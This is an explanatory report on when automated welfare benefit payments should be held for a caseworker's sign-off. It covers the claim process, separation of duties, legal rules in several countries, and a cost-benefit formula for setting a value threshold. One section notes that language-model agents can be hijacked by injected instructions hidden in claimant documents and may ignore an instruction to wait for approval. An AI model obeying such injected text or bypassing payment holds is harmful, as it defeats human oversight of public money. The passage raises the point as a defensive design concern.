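# When an automated benefit payment should be held for a caseworker

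## How a benefit payment is decided, authorised and released

Welfare agencies pay pensions, survivor benefits, disability support and means-tested aid to people who meet conditions in law. In some programmes, software now both decides the claim and releases the money, so a payment can go from application to bank account with no person involved, which is called a straight-through payment. An agency that allows such payments has to choose which ones a caseworker should see first. A hold stops a payment from being released until a person has acted on it, and a sign-off is the recorded act by which a named official releases it. Agencies can set a value threshold above which software may not pay alone. They can also hold payments that meet a risk criterion, such as a mismatch between two databases or a high score from a model that estimates how likely the payment is to be wrong.

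Each hold takes up a caseworker's time and keeps a claimant waiting, and most of these claimants may be owed exactly what the software calculated. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends partly on the stage of the claim at which it happens.

### One claim from application to correction

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit, Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, to the spouses, children and parents of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes how staff handle these claims by hand, and the steps are much the same for other benefits.

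A widow applies to VA for a benefit and sends her husband's death certificate. A claims processor reviews the file and gathers any missing evidence, such as proof of the marriage or medical records that might link the cause of death to military service. VA calls this developing the claim. A different processor weighs the evidence and decides whether the law entitles her to the benefit. If it does, staff work out the award, which consists of a monthly amount and an effective date (the day from which the benefit counts). They should check the date as carefully as the amount, because a date one year too early adds a year of back payments. One employee puts the decision into effect as an award, another authorises it, and VA writes to the widow with the amount and the date.

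The agency then adds the authorised award to a payment file, a batch list of payees, accounts and sums that it sends to a treasury or a bank. An error may be corrected later if the widow appeals or an auditor finds that the effective date was wrong. The agency then pays arrears, changes future payments or asks for money back.

An agency can apply a value threshold only after calculating the payment, so the earliest point for a hold by value is between calculation and authorisation. For most purposes this is also the best point, because the evidence is on file, the amount is fixed and, in VA's sequence, the letter has not yet gone out. The agency can apply a risk criterion earlier, for instance when the date of death on the form differs from the one in a register. There is no payment to hold at that stage, so the agency moves the claim from the automated stream to a caseworker.

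A later hold, placed after authorisation, suits checks that need the whole batch, such as a search for two claimants with the same bank account. The agency can place this hold only until it sends the payment file.

Once a payment has been released, the remaining option is recovery. A hold delays the claimant's money while the agency still has it, but recovery requires the agency to establish a debt and collect it from someone who may have already spent the money. Recovery can also produce its own errors. In a commentary on automated government, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, recall Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission later condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal. Holding outgoing payments would not have helped those people,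 because the errors were in the debts.

A single hold at the start of a monthly benefit protects every payment that follows. Stopping a later payment is harsher because the person already lives on the money, even if the caseworker sees the same screen in both cases.

### Why one person decides and another releases

Separation of duties means that whoever decides an award may not also release it. VA applies a narrow version of this rule, under which the same veterans service representative may not both implement a decision and authorise it.

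The reasons for the rule apply even to a paper ledger. A clerk who could both approve a claimant and send the money could invent a claimant and pay himself. If a second clerk must release the payment, the first needs an accomplice. The second clerk also has no earlier judgement to defend, and so may notice a wrong date or a missing certificate. Both protections depend on the second clerk's independence, and weaken if that clerk releases payments without checking them.

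A straight-through payment involves neither clerk. One program reads the documents, applies the conditions and authorises the money. Adding a second program as a checker helps little if it uses the same extracted data, because a misread date of death will pass both. Some of the work is still divided when the system is built. For VA's automated survivor claims, one office wrote the rules and another wrote the code. But they did that before the claims arrived, so a person reviews an individual payment only if the agency holds it for sign-off.

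An agency can use account permissions to apply part of the old rule to software. The account a program uses to draft awards does not need permission to authorise them, and if the agency withholds that permission, the two duties stay separate whatever the program does.

### Rules, models and agents

Government announcements tend to use "AI" for three kinds of software that differ in how they go wrong.

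A fixed-rules system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, so the same facts always give the same result. The VA Office of Inspector General points out that a mistake in a rule recurs until someone repairs it. VA's automated system for survivor claims works this way, and it also authorises the payment.

A predictive model learns patterns from past cases and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a claim contains an error. The estimate leads to a payment only when someone attaches a rule to it, such as paying every claim below a certain risk score. A model's errors are less consistent than a rule's, but they can fall heavily on particular groups. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a self-learning system in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk, and about 35,000 families faced false accusations of fraud.

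An agent built on a language model takes a goal in ordinary words and chooses its own steps towards it. It might read the application, query a register, write to an employer and fill in the award screen. If it had credentials for the payment system, it could do anything in that system that a caseworker can. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, told a conference in June 2026 that such systems are "nondeterministic" and can do unexpected things, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. He wanted agencies to keep testing and sampling them in production. He also mentioned injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to a system through the text it processes. This is a practical concern for benefit claims, which consist largely of text and documents that claimants supply.

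In a fixed-rules system, the hold can be another rule. With an agent, the hold should be built into the payment system, where the agent cannot alter it, because the model processes an instruction to wait for approval as more text and may not follow it.

### What was paying benefits in late 2026

Fixed rules were already releasing benefits on their own, as at VA, and models were advising the people who decide. Public announcements up to late November 2026 do not appear to describe a language-model agent that releases benefits. The nearest case is from Kazakhstan.

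Kazakhstan's labour minister, Askarbek Yertayev, told a government meeting that software had made 12,000 automatic awards since July 2026, as reported in BAQ.KZ's *99 тысяч заявок на АСП обработали с помощью ИИ в Казахстане* (2026). The system identifies the recipient, checks the data and awards the payment without the district and regional approvals that were previously required. Some services now take ten minutes instead of two days, and much of that saving presumably comes from no longer having a second person approve the award. A platform that joins award, decision and disbursement has also run in all 20 regions since June 2026, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *AI Increases Objectivity and Speed in Provision of Social Services* (2026).

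There is too little evidence to call this an agent, because the news report of Yertayev's speech does not identify the type of software, and fixed rules can match a person's records against state databases. The report also gives no error rate, so the 12,000 awards show little beyond the system's speed. It is also unclear whether a Kazakh pilot for pensions uses an agent. Мой ГОРОД's *Размер пенсий казахстанцев будет формировать «компьютер»* describes a system that uses "scoring by age" to open a pension file, checks the work record and awards the pension without an application, reducing six steps to one. Checking whether someone has reached pension age requires only a fixed threshold, even though the word "scoring" suggests a predictive model.

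For other benefits, the same ministry leaves the decision with people. In targeted social assistance, software examines photographs and video of an applicant's home and recommends whether the household is in need, which lightens the work of local commissions. In disability assessment, it drafts a decision from the medical record. The minister put the number of applications at 99,000 for social assistance and 151,000 for disability assessment, far more than the automatic awards. For one-off payments by local authorities, including those for public holidays, the software selects recipients and drafts the award, but the local authority makes the final decision to pay (Kazinform, *Получателей госпомощи в Казахстане начнут определять с помощью ИИ*, 2026), so every such payment is in effect held for a person to approve.

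Benefit decisions can draw on large amounts of merged data. Kazakhstan's Digital Family Card combines data from more than 30 state systems, covering over 20 million people in 6.2 million households, and Profit.kz's *Искусственный интеллект и новые алгоритмы меняют правила назначения соцвыплат в Казахстане* (2026) reports that local officials check the records against how people actually live. This suggests that officials do not assume the merged record is correct, which is a reason for caution when a payment is based on it alone.

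The United Arab Emirates made the largest promise in April 2026, when its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. Those categories are too broad to show whether the list includes benefits.

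The agents that followed do other work. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes the first four, which support procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. By the end of October, the examples in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency WAM, included licence renewals, vehicle registration and electricity connections. When these services involve money, it is mostly residents paying fees and fines to the state. A mistake in these services can still hurt someone, but it does not send public money to the wrong account.

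The UAE may have softened its promise. The April statement refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making". WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the strategy that the cabinet approved in November as aiming at "models supported by Agentic AI", which a caseworker with a good AI assistant could satisfy. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, had already made this distinction in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thought 50% was achievable if it counted AI-assisted services, but that full autonomy in complex areas would be much harder.

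Under a UAE design guide from August, AI agents should pass exceptional cases to a specialised employee and obtain the customer's approval before acting (Khaleej Times, *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI*, 2026). For a benefit payment, the customer's approval could not replace a sign-off, since a claimant about to be overpaid has little reason to object.

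Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE plan reckless. They imagine a single mother whose childcare benefit stops when an agent flags her bank activity, and who has no human to appeal to. They say such harm follows documented patterns. The Dutch and Australian cases support this for automated decisions in general, but they are weaker evidence about agents because they involved older kinds of software. The example is still useful because it shows one of the four possible outcomes when a system chooses whether to hold a payment.

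### The four outcomes of a hold decision

A payment is either right or wrong, and the system either holds it or releases it. In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 payments ready, 200 of them are wrong, and its criteria hold 500 of the 10,000.

| | Held for a caseworker | Released without review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 120: a chance to correct it | 80: missed errors |
| Right payment | 380: false holds | 9,420: paid on time |

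If her claim was sound, the mother in the example is one of the 380. These criteria are fairly good by one measure, since they hold 60% of the wrong payments while stopping only 5% of all payments. But about three of every four people in the queue are waiting for a payment that was correct.

After a wrong payment is held, a reviewer still has to correct it. Suppose reviewers have a catch rate of 75%, meaning they correct three quarters of the wrong payments they see. They fix 90 of the 120 wrong payments that were held and approve the other 30. With the 80 that were never held, that leaves 110 missed errors. Suppose reviewers also have a wrongful stop rate of 5%, so they refuse or cut 19 of the 380 right payments that were held. The agency started with 200 errors and ends with 129, of which 19 are new. It corrects 45% of the wrong payments, which is the share held multiplied by the catch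 rate (0.60 × 0.75). If either the criteria or the reviewers miss most errors, the agency will correct few of them, however well the other stage works.

A payment that is too small should count as wrong, as should one that is too large. The VA Office of Inspector General counts a payment as improper if the agency should not have made it, sent it to the wrong person or got the amount wrong. Among the faults it found in VA's automated survivor claims, surviving spouses were not paid an additional amount for a caregiver's help. Holds work badly for underpayments. A payment that is too small is more likely to fall below the value threshold for a hold, and a risk score built to find overpayments is not designed to flag it. If the payment is held, the claimant, who was owed more, receives nothing until a caseworker reviews the case.

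Holding payments cannot catch a wrongful refusal, because there is no payment to hold. Газета СПБ РУ's *Жителей России предупредили о рисках внедрения ИИ в социальную поддержку* reports second-hand that a mother of five in St Petersburg received 15 refusals in a row after a software update, because the system no longer recognised her relationship to her child. The evidence is thin, but the fault is plausible, and no payment threshold would have brought her case to a caseworker. An agency can review a share of its refusals, or it can bar its software from refusing claims. VA does the latter for survivor claims. Its automated system can grant claims but passes any it cannot grant to staff.

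## Which payments the law lets a system make without a person

Like VA, Social Security Scotland, which pays devolved benefits, bans automated refusals, and it does so across several programmes. It automates a decision only when the outcome favours the claimant, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. Other rules differ on where a person is needed. The US Congress asked VA to keep people in charge of approvals, Canada ties its safeguards to the likely impact of a system, and the requirements in UK law depend on how much a person actually does. An agency has to work through the rules that bind it before it sets a value threshold, because a hold that satisfies one kind of rule can fail to satisfy another.

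### Grants without refusals

When a parent applies for Scottish Child Payment, software checks the claim against the award criteria and makes the award if the claim meets them. If it does not, a caseworker assesses the claim by hand. Carer Support Payment, Carer's Allowance Supplement and two winter heating payments work in much the same way. Social Security Scotland also automates some transfers from UK-wide disability benefits to its own Adult Disability Payment, if the records it receives from the Department for Work and Pensions match and meet its criteria. These appear to be fixed-rules systems, since each check has only two results.

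One reason to treat grants and refusals differently is who bears a mistake. A wrongful refusal falls on one household, which may have no other income and may not know how to appeal. A wrongful grant costs public money, and the agency can look for it later in its own records. Another reason is that a failed check is poor evidence that the claimant is ineligible. To grant a claim, the software has to find that every condition holds, and it may fail to do so only because it could not read a certificate or match a surname, whereas a caseworker can ask for the missing document.

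This reasoning protects entitlement much better than it protects the amount. A claimant who meets every condition but receives £20 a week too little has still had a favourable decision, and under the Scottish rule no caseworker needs to see it. Besides the unpaid caregiver amounts, the VA Office of Inspector General found overpayments among VA's automated grants, and an overpayment stops favouring the claimant once the agency asks for the money back.

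A mistaken grant can also be hard to undo. Under VA's regulations, a finding in the claimant's favour, for example that the death resulted from military service, binds later decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. This spares a widow from proving the same fact twice, but it also means that a caseworker cannot change the finding at the next review just because they would have decided it differently. That is a reason to have a caseworker check the claim before the grant.

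Some people miss out on a payment without being refused one. For two of Scotland's Best Start Grants, which help with the costs of early learning and starting school, the software first checks for a current award of Scottish Child Payment. If it finds none, it does nothing more, and the family has to apply. A ban on automated refusals does not help an eligible family that never learns it should apply. A wrong award of Scottish Child Payment could also trigger a wrong grant.

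The Scottish rule describes the agency's own practice, so it is easier to change than a statute. It also lets the agency choose which grants to hold. If software may make any favourable decision, it may release £10,000 of arrears without a caseworker, just as it may release £50.

### Approvals reserved for people

Congress took nearly the opposite approach for veterans. The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its benefits technology in fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Under section 701(b), VA had to describe how it would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make the decisions that approve claims and grant benefits. Read literally, these principles call for a person to approve every grant, however small.

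VA makes them anyway, and its lawyers have argued that it may. In an opinion of 3 August 2022, a week before the act became law, VA's Office of General Counsel described the principles as "aspirational and permissive". Congress had written "should" rather than "must", and the section required VA only to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles, not to follow them. Counsel concluded that VA could continue to process and pay certain survivor benefits automatically.

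Counsel's reading of the act's wording is reasonable. Congress has been firmer elsewhere, as when it required the Social Security Administration to review half of certain disability awards. But even under counsel's reading, VA had to describe what it was doing, and the Inspector General found that it had not done so fully. VA did not disclose in either its March 2023 plan or its December 2024 supplement that software was granting some death benefits with no human involvement. Its legal position therefore looks weaker on disclosure than on the payments themselves. The Inspector General recommended that VA ask its lawyers whether the plan complied with the act. VA agreed in principle, consulted them again and set a target of 30 June 2026 for completing the work.

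Congress had accepted automation in an easier kind of case. Since 2014, VA has made fully automated grants under section 1318 of the veterans' benefits code, which covers survivors of veterans who had a total disability rating when they died. VA told the Inspector General that these grants are based on a process that Congress later codified in section 101 of Public Law 114-315, which does not require the survivor to file a formal claim. VA already has the disability rating, so there is little evidence to weigh. Claims under section 1310 are harder because VA has to decide whether the cause of death was connected to military service. VA automated those decisions later.

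The two provisions suggest a workable rule under which software can pay a claim when entitlement follows from facts already on record, and a person decides any claim that requires weighing evidence. This would divide survivor claims between software and staff regardless of the amount.

### Discretion and impact

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do even though the claimant meets the conditions. It has a margin of judgement when the law leaves it to assess whether a loosely worded condition is met.

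A fixed allowance for each child would normally involve no discretion, while a hardship grant that an official may adjust to the family's circumstances would. The amount is irrelevant, so software could release a large sum under a fixed formula, but a discretionary grant of €100 would need an official.

The test is harder to apply when a mostly mechanical benefit contains one discretionary step. Suppose an agency pays a fixed allowance but may accept a late application for good reason. Nearly every claim is suitable for automation, but the system has to detect late ones and pass them to staff. A missed deadline is therefore a risk criterion that comes from the law itself. Social benefits also have a separate provision on fully automated decisions, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code (reproduced in Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *SGB X*). A benefits agency should start from that provision,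 because section 35a belongs to the general law.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The weighted answers place the system at one of four levels, from little to very high impact, and the department applies the requirements for that level in Appendix C of the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that systems at levels 2 to 4 need peer review.

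One published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, appears to concern a machine-learning system for managing the Employment Insurance workload. The system scored 30 and was rated level 1. At that level, decisions may be made without direct human involvement, and the department doesn't have to get a peer review or notify claimants in advance. It must still publish a meaningful explanation of common decision results, including a general description of the system's role in the process.

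The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to partial as well as full automation, even when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having someone quickly sign off on everything.

The drawback is that the level applies to the whole system, while individual payments within it can differ enormously. A programme that usually pays small sums may occasionally owe someone years of arrears, and its low score is a poor guide to that payment. However, departments must update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, so a tool that began by sorting claims and later gained the power to pay them should go through the questionnaire again. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out revisions to the directive,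 so a department should check the current version of Appendix C before relying on an older assessment.

### When a sign-off counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK inherited from the European Union, generally prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new framework as more permissive and led by safeguards.

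A UK agency may therefore pay many benefits without a person, but it owes the claimant the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only when software makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human has been meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains how it interprets each of these conditions in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

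Approving a benefit counts as a significant decision, just as refusing one does. An agency is therefore not exempt from the rules just because it automates only favourable outcomes. One of the ICO's examples is a social security system that uses profiling to decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation.

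It is less clear how the rules apply to fixed-rules software. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule a human has already set makes no decision of its own. Its example is a business that accepts some types of payment card and rejects others. An agency could argue the same about software that checks the conditions for Scottish Child Payment. But the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that a system can fall within the rules even if it uses no AI or complex algorithm.

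It is safer to assume that checking entitlement to a benefit is a decision. A card's type is obvious, but whether someone counts as a carer or a surviving spouse depends on an assessment of their circumstances. Assuming otherwise would also deny safeguards to people whose payments are among the most likely to be made without anyone checking them.

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer also needs to see the relevant data, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the decision. The agency should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. A review by a clerk who sees only a name, an amount and a release button would fail this test, even though the payment record would contain a sign-off.

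Suppose an agency holds every payment above £5,000 and releases the rest automatically. If its reviewers meet the ICO's criteria, the payments they approve no longer count as solely automated. The smaller payments still do, so their recipients are entitled to the safeguards. Holding a random 2% of the smaller payments would help the agency measure errors, but the other 98% would still be solely automated. This is why the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement.

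The reviewer must also act before the agency applies the decision to the claimant, while it can still be changed. A hold between calculation and authorisation comfortably meets this condition. A hold after authorisation is riskier, because the agency may already have written to the claimant and could be said to have applied the decision before any money moved. Designing the system, typing in the data, or reviewing a decision only if someone complains does not meet the requirement. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and a person looks at a case only when the customer challenges the result, so the original decision is still solely automated.

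In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An agency should therefore not assume that its existing approval step meets the test.

A hold may itself be an automated decision. The ICO gives the example of a system that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud, which can be a significant decision because of its effect on the person's finances. It also treats a hospital's ranking of patients by predicted risk as automated decision-making when no person is meaningfully involved. Stopping a pension for three weeks because of a risk score closely resembles freezing the account, and software that orders a queue by risk score resembles the hospital's ranking. These are inferences from examples about other services, but they suggest that the decision to put someone in the queue may still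 count as automated even if a caseworker later reviews the case carefully.

Some holds will not have a significant effect. For example, a week's delay to a one-off grant may do little harm to a household with savings. For decisions made at scale, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can identify who faces significant effects. A benefits agency will rarely know enough about claimants' savings and debts to do that.

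Disability benefits are subject to a stricter rule because they depend on health information, which UK law treats as special category data. An agency may base an automated decision even partly on such data only under certain conditions. One is the person's explicit consent. Another, which fits a public agency better, is that the law requires or authorises the decision and a recognised condition of substantial public interest also applies. The rule covers all awards, regardless of difficulty or amount. In November 2026 the regulator updated its guidance on special category data, including its use in automated decisions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

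The new articles are in force, but the detailed tests above come from a draft. The ICO (2026) consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator had indicated final guidance would follow in the summer. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and ADM as forthcoming. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. The code would carry more weight than the guidance because courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases.

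The code may also cover agents. In October the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations manage them, and set out what it expects in the meantime. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the ICO as expecting organisations to choose deliberately how much autonomy an agent has, and to support that choice with permissions and approval thresholds proportionate to the risk. The ICO also cites human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging approach. These expectations come closer than the other rules to asking for a threshold, but they concern the risk from what an agent can do with personal data. An agency that holds only large payments could still leave an agent free to send a claimant's medical file to the wrong person.

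None of these rules names a sum above which a person must sign.

| Rule | What software may pay alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Scotland's practice of automating favourable decisions only | Awards that meet the criteria in the listed programmes | Cases that fail the automatic check in most programmes; manual applications for Best Start Grants |
| US PACT Act of 2022, section 701(b): principles for VA's plan, which VA's lawyers regard as non-binding | Nothing, if read literally; certain survivor benefits, on VA's reading | Every approval, if read literally |
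| Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a: general law, with a separate provision for social benefits | Payments for which a legal provision permits automation and no discretion or margin of judgement exists | Decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgement |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, section 6.1 and Appendix C: text under revision since at least 2024 | Decisions by level 1 systems | Depends on the requirements for the system's impact level |
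| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D: in force since 5 February 2026, with guidance still in draft in spring 2026 | Most benefits, if the agency provides the safeguards | Human intervention as a safeguard; a full review before the decision applies, if the agency wants it not to count as solely automated |
| UK GDPR limits on automated decisions that use health data: also in force | Awards with explicit consent, or with legal authority and a public interest condition | Awards that meet none of the permitted conditions |

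## Setting the amount above which a person must sign

An agency that has to choose its own threshold can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on how often the agency's payments are wrong and how many of the wrong ones its reviewers would correct, and the agency may not know either figure well.

### When a review pays for itself

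Suppose software has calculated a payment and the agency must decide whether to hold it. Seven quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the payment is wrong
- A, the amount at stake
- q, the catch rate
- r, the share of a wrong payment that the agency would recover later anyway
- f, the wrongful stop rate
- C, the cost of one review, which is mostly staff time
- D, the harm that the delay does to a claimant whose payment was right, expressed in money

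A review saves money only if the payment is wrong, the reviewer corrects it, and the agency would not have recovered the money later. The expected saving is therefore p × q × A × (1 − r). The costs are the review itself, the harm of delay, and the money that reviewers wrongly withhold. The last two arise only when the payment was right, so each carries a factor of 1 − p. A review is worthwhile when:

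p × q × A × (1 − r) > C + (1 − p) × D + (1 − p) × f × A

The threshold is the amount at which the two sides are equal:

A = [C + (1 − p) × D] ÷ [p × q × (1 − r) − (1 − p) × f]

In an invented example, a review costs 40, and delaying a correct payment does harm valued at 15. The agency later recovers 30% of the money it pays wrongly. Its reviewers catch 60% of wrong payments and never stop a correct one. If 2% of payments are wrong, the cost and expected harm of a review total 54.70 (40 + 0.98 × 15), whatever the size of the payment. The review saves an average of 0.0084 (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.7) per unit of money paid, so the savings exceed 54.70 only for payments above about 6,500, which is the threshold.

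| Payments that are wrong (p) | Catch rate (q) | Wrongful stop rate (f) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0 | About 6,500 |
| 10% | 60% | 0 | About 1,270 |
| 2% | 20% | 0 | About 19,500 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.5% | About 15,600 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.86% or more | None: review never pays |

If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, as in the third row, the agency should send them fewer payments, not more, until they improve, because each review costs the same as before but catches a third as many errors.

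### When no amount is large enough

In the last row of the table, a bigger payment does not strengthen the case for review, because the loss from wrongful stops grows along with the saving. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers save 0.84 for every 100 in payments they examine. If they wrongly stop 1% of correct payments, they also withhold 0.98 from people who were entitled to it. On a payment of 100,000, the expected saving is 840 and the expected loss to claimants is 980, before counting staff time or delay.

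The limit is so low because 98 of every 100 payments in the example are right, so reviewers have many more chances to withhold a correct payment than to stop a wrong one. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, 24% of those in the queue were wrong. If 30% of the losses could be recovered later anyway, those reviewers would prevent 12.6 losses per 100 payments examined and wrongly withhold 3.8 payments. If the same people reviewed ordinary payments with an error rate of 2%, they would prevent about 1 loss per 100 and wrongly withhold 4.9 payments. The main weakness of using a value threshold alone is that it selects payments for their size even if nearly all of them are right.

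The formula treats a wrongful stop as permanent, which overstates the loss if claimants can appeal. If they win back half the money, the highest tolerable wrongful stop rate doubles to about 1.7%. But losing 100 probably harms a household with no savings more than it harms the treasury. Giving the household's loss twice the weight would bring the rate back to 0.86%. No choice of weight is neutral, so the agency should record the one it chose.

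### What counts as the amount at stake

For a one-off grant, the amount at stake is at most the sum on the caseworker's screen, but for a recurring benefit it is the expected total of the payments. With a threshold of 6,500, a new award of 400 a month should be held if nobody would look at it again for three years, because an error in the decision to grant it puts 14,400 at risk, plus any back payment. If the agency rechecks every award after a year, the figure is 4,800 and the award can be paid without a hold. The other side of the formula should also use the expected total, because a claimant whom a reviewer wrongly refuses loses every month's payment.

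The formula treats the whole of a wrong payment as wrong, but most wrong payments are only partly wrong. An agency can correct for this by replacing p, in the saving, with the share of money that is wrong. The difference can be large. *Accuracy of Manual Actions for Old-Age, Survivors and Disability Insurance Underpayments* (US Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General, 2019) examined back payments that the administration's employees had entered by hand because its software could not process them. In a random sample of 50 records from three of the administration's centres, nine (18%) had errors, but the errors came to $14,831 against $648,862 paid (about 2%). With the other values from the invented example, 18% gives a threshold of about 700 and 2% gives one of about 5,400. The 2% is rough, because the auditors followed some errors beyond the original payment, and most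 of these payments had already been through a second check.

The chance of an error may also rise with the amount. In the audit, five of the ten records with the largest payments ($74,145 to $123,849) were wrong, compared with 22 of the other 150, or about 15%. Ten records is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible, since a large back payment usually covers many months in which the claimant's income or household may have changed. An agency should estimate p separately for small and large payments, because a single average would set the threshold too high if large payments go wrong more often.

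The recoverable share, r, also varies, and the agency should calculate it net of collection costs. The Empire Justice Center's *OIG Report*, an advocacy group's summary of a May 2026 audit of SSA, reports that collection was not worth the cost for 20% of 250 small overpayments. For payments like those, r may be close to zero or negative.

### A limit that rose fivefold in India

India's Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), which manages employees' retirement savings, has one of the clearest published limits on what software may pay alone. Members can withdraw some of their savings early as an advance, and during the pandemic EPFO began settling advances for illness automatically. In March, a minister told India's upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that the limit for automatic settlement had risen to 100,000 rupees and that automatic settlement now also covered advances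 for housing, education and marriage. The limit rose to 500,000 rupees in June, according to the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *EPFO Enhances Auto-Settlement Limit for Advance Claims to ₹5 Lakhs* (2025). EPFO processes these claims within three days, without human involvement. Outlook Money describes the software as settling claims that meet all the required conditions, so it appears to apply fixed rules.

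The share of advances settled automatically has grown quickly. Republic World's *EPFO Hikes Auto-Settlement Limit For PF Advance Claims* puts it at 31% in the financial year 2023–24, when software settled about 9 million claims, and at 59% in 2024–25, when it settled 23.4 million. The share was around 70% in the first two and a half months of 2025–26, before the limit rose in June. By April 2026 it had reached nearly 74%, according to Lokmat Times.

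The limit increased fivefold, but the share of claims settled automatically rose by only about four percentage points. Two snapshots ten months apart cannot isolate the effect of the limit, but they suggest that most advances were already under 100,000 rupees, or that conditions other than the amount sent the remaining claims to staff. The earlier rise from 31% to 59% is also hard to attribute to the limit, because EPFO was opening automatic settlement to new kinds of claim at the same time.

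The ministry presents the policy as a success on speed and volume, but gives no error or fraud rate. Without one, the figures show how many claims were processed without staff, but not whether 500,000 rupees is the right limit. An official told Outlook Money that EPFO's executive head could raise the limit without approval from the board, which includes employers and trade unions.

These advances are members' own savings, as Outlook Money points out. A member who takes an advance for a purpose the rules do not allow has spent their own retirement money early, and the loss to anyone else is small. If an impostor takes it, the member may lose the entire sum. A provident fund therefore has good reason to be relaxed about eligibility and strict about identity and bank details. A welfare agency loses public money in both cases, so it should not copy the fund's limit.

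### The $15,000 line for back payments in the United States

SSA has a closer equivalent in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a tax-funded benefit for people with little money who are disabled, blind or at least 65. New recipients are often due several months of back payments, which SSA calls underpayments. Its software, which appears to work by fixed rules, automatically releases most back payments of less than $15,000 to people already receiving the benefit. *Supplemental Security Income (SSI) Underpayment Due* (Social Security Administration, 2025) lists exceptions, including cases where the recipient also owes SSA money or a child's money must go into a dedicated account.

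The software holds payments from $15,000 to $49,999.99 until a second employee releases them. The Social Security Administration's *Basic Requirements of Supplemental Security Income Underpayment Review* (2024) requires one employee, who may have decided the original claim, to recheck everything except the disability and search databases for undisclosed wages and unemployment pay. A different employee then checks the amount and any letter written by hand, corrects mistakes, records the review and releases the money.

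SSA adjusts this rule in two ways that other agencies could copy. It applies the threshold to the amount "at risk", which is the back payment minus whatever another Social Security benefit may offset. It also exempts low-risk cases from the full review. These are new claims that the software itself calculated and in which the claimant had only certain simple types of income and living arrangements throughout the period. An employee must still select the low-risk release on screen, and the software raises an alert if the case does not fit the low-risk profile.

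The threshold had been $5,000 since May 1992. US consumer prices more than doubled over the next three decades, so each year the rule applied to back payments worth less in real terms. Adjusting for inflation would have raised the threshold to roughly $11,000 by 2024. SSA tripled it to $15,000 on 16 March of that year.

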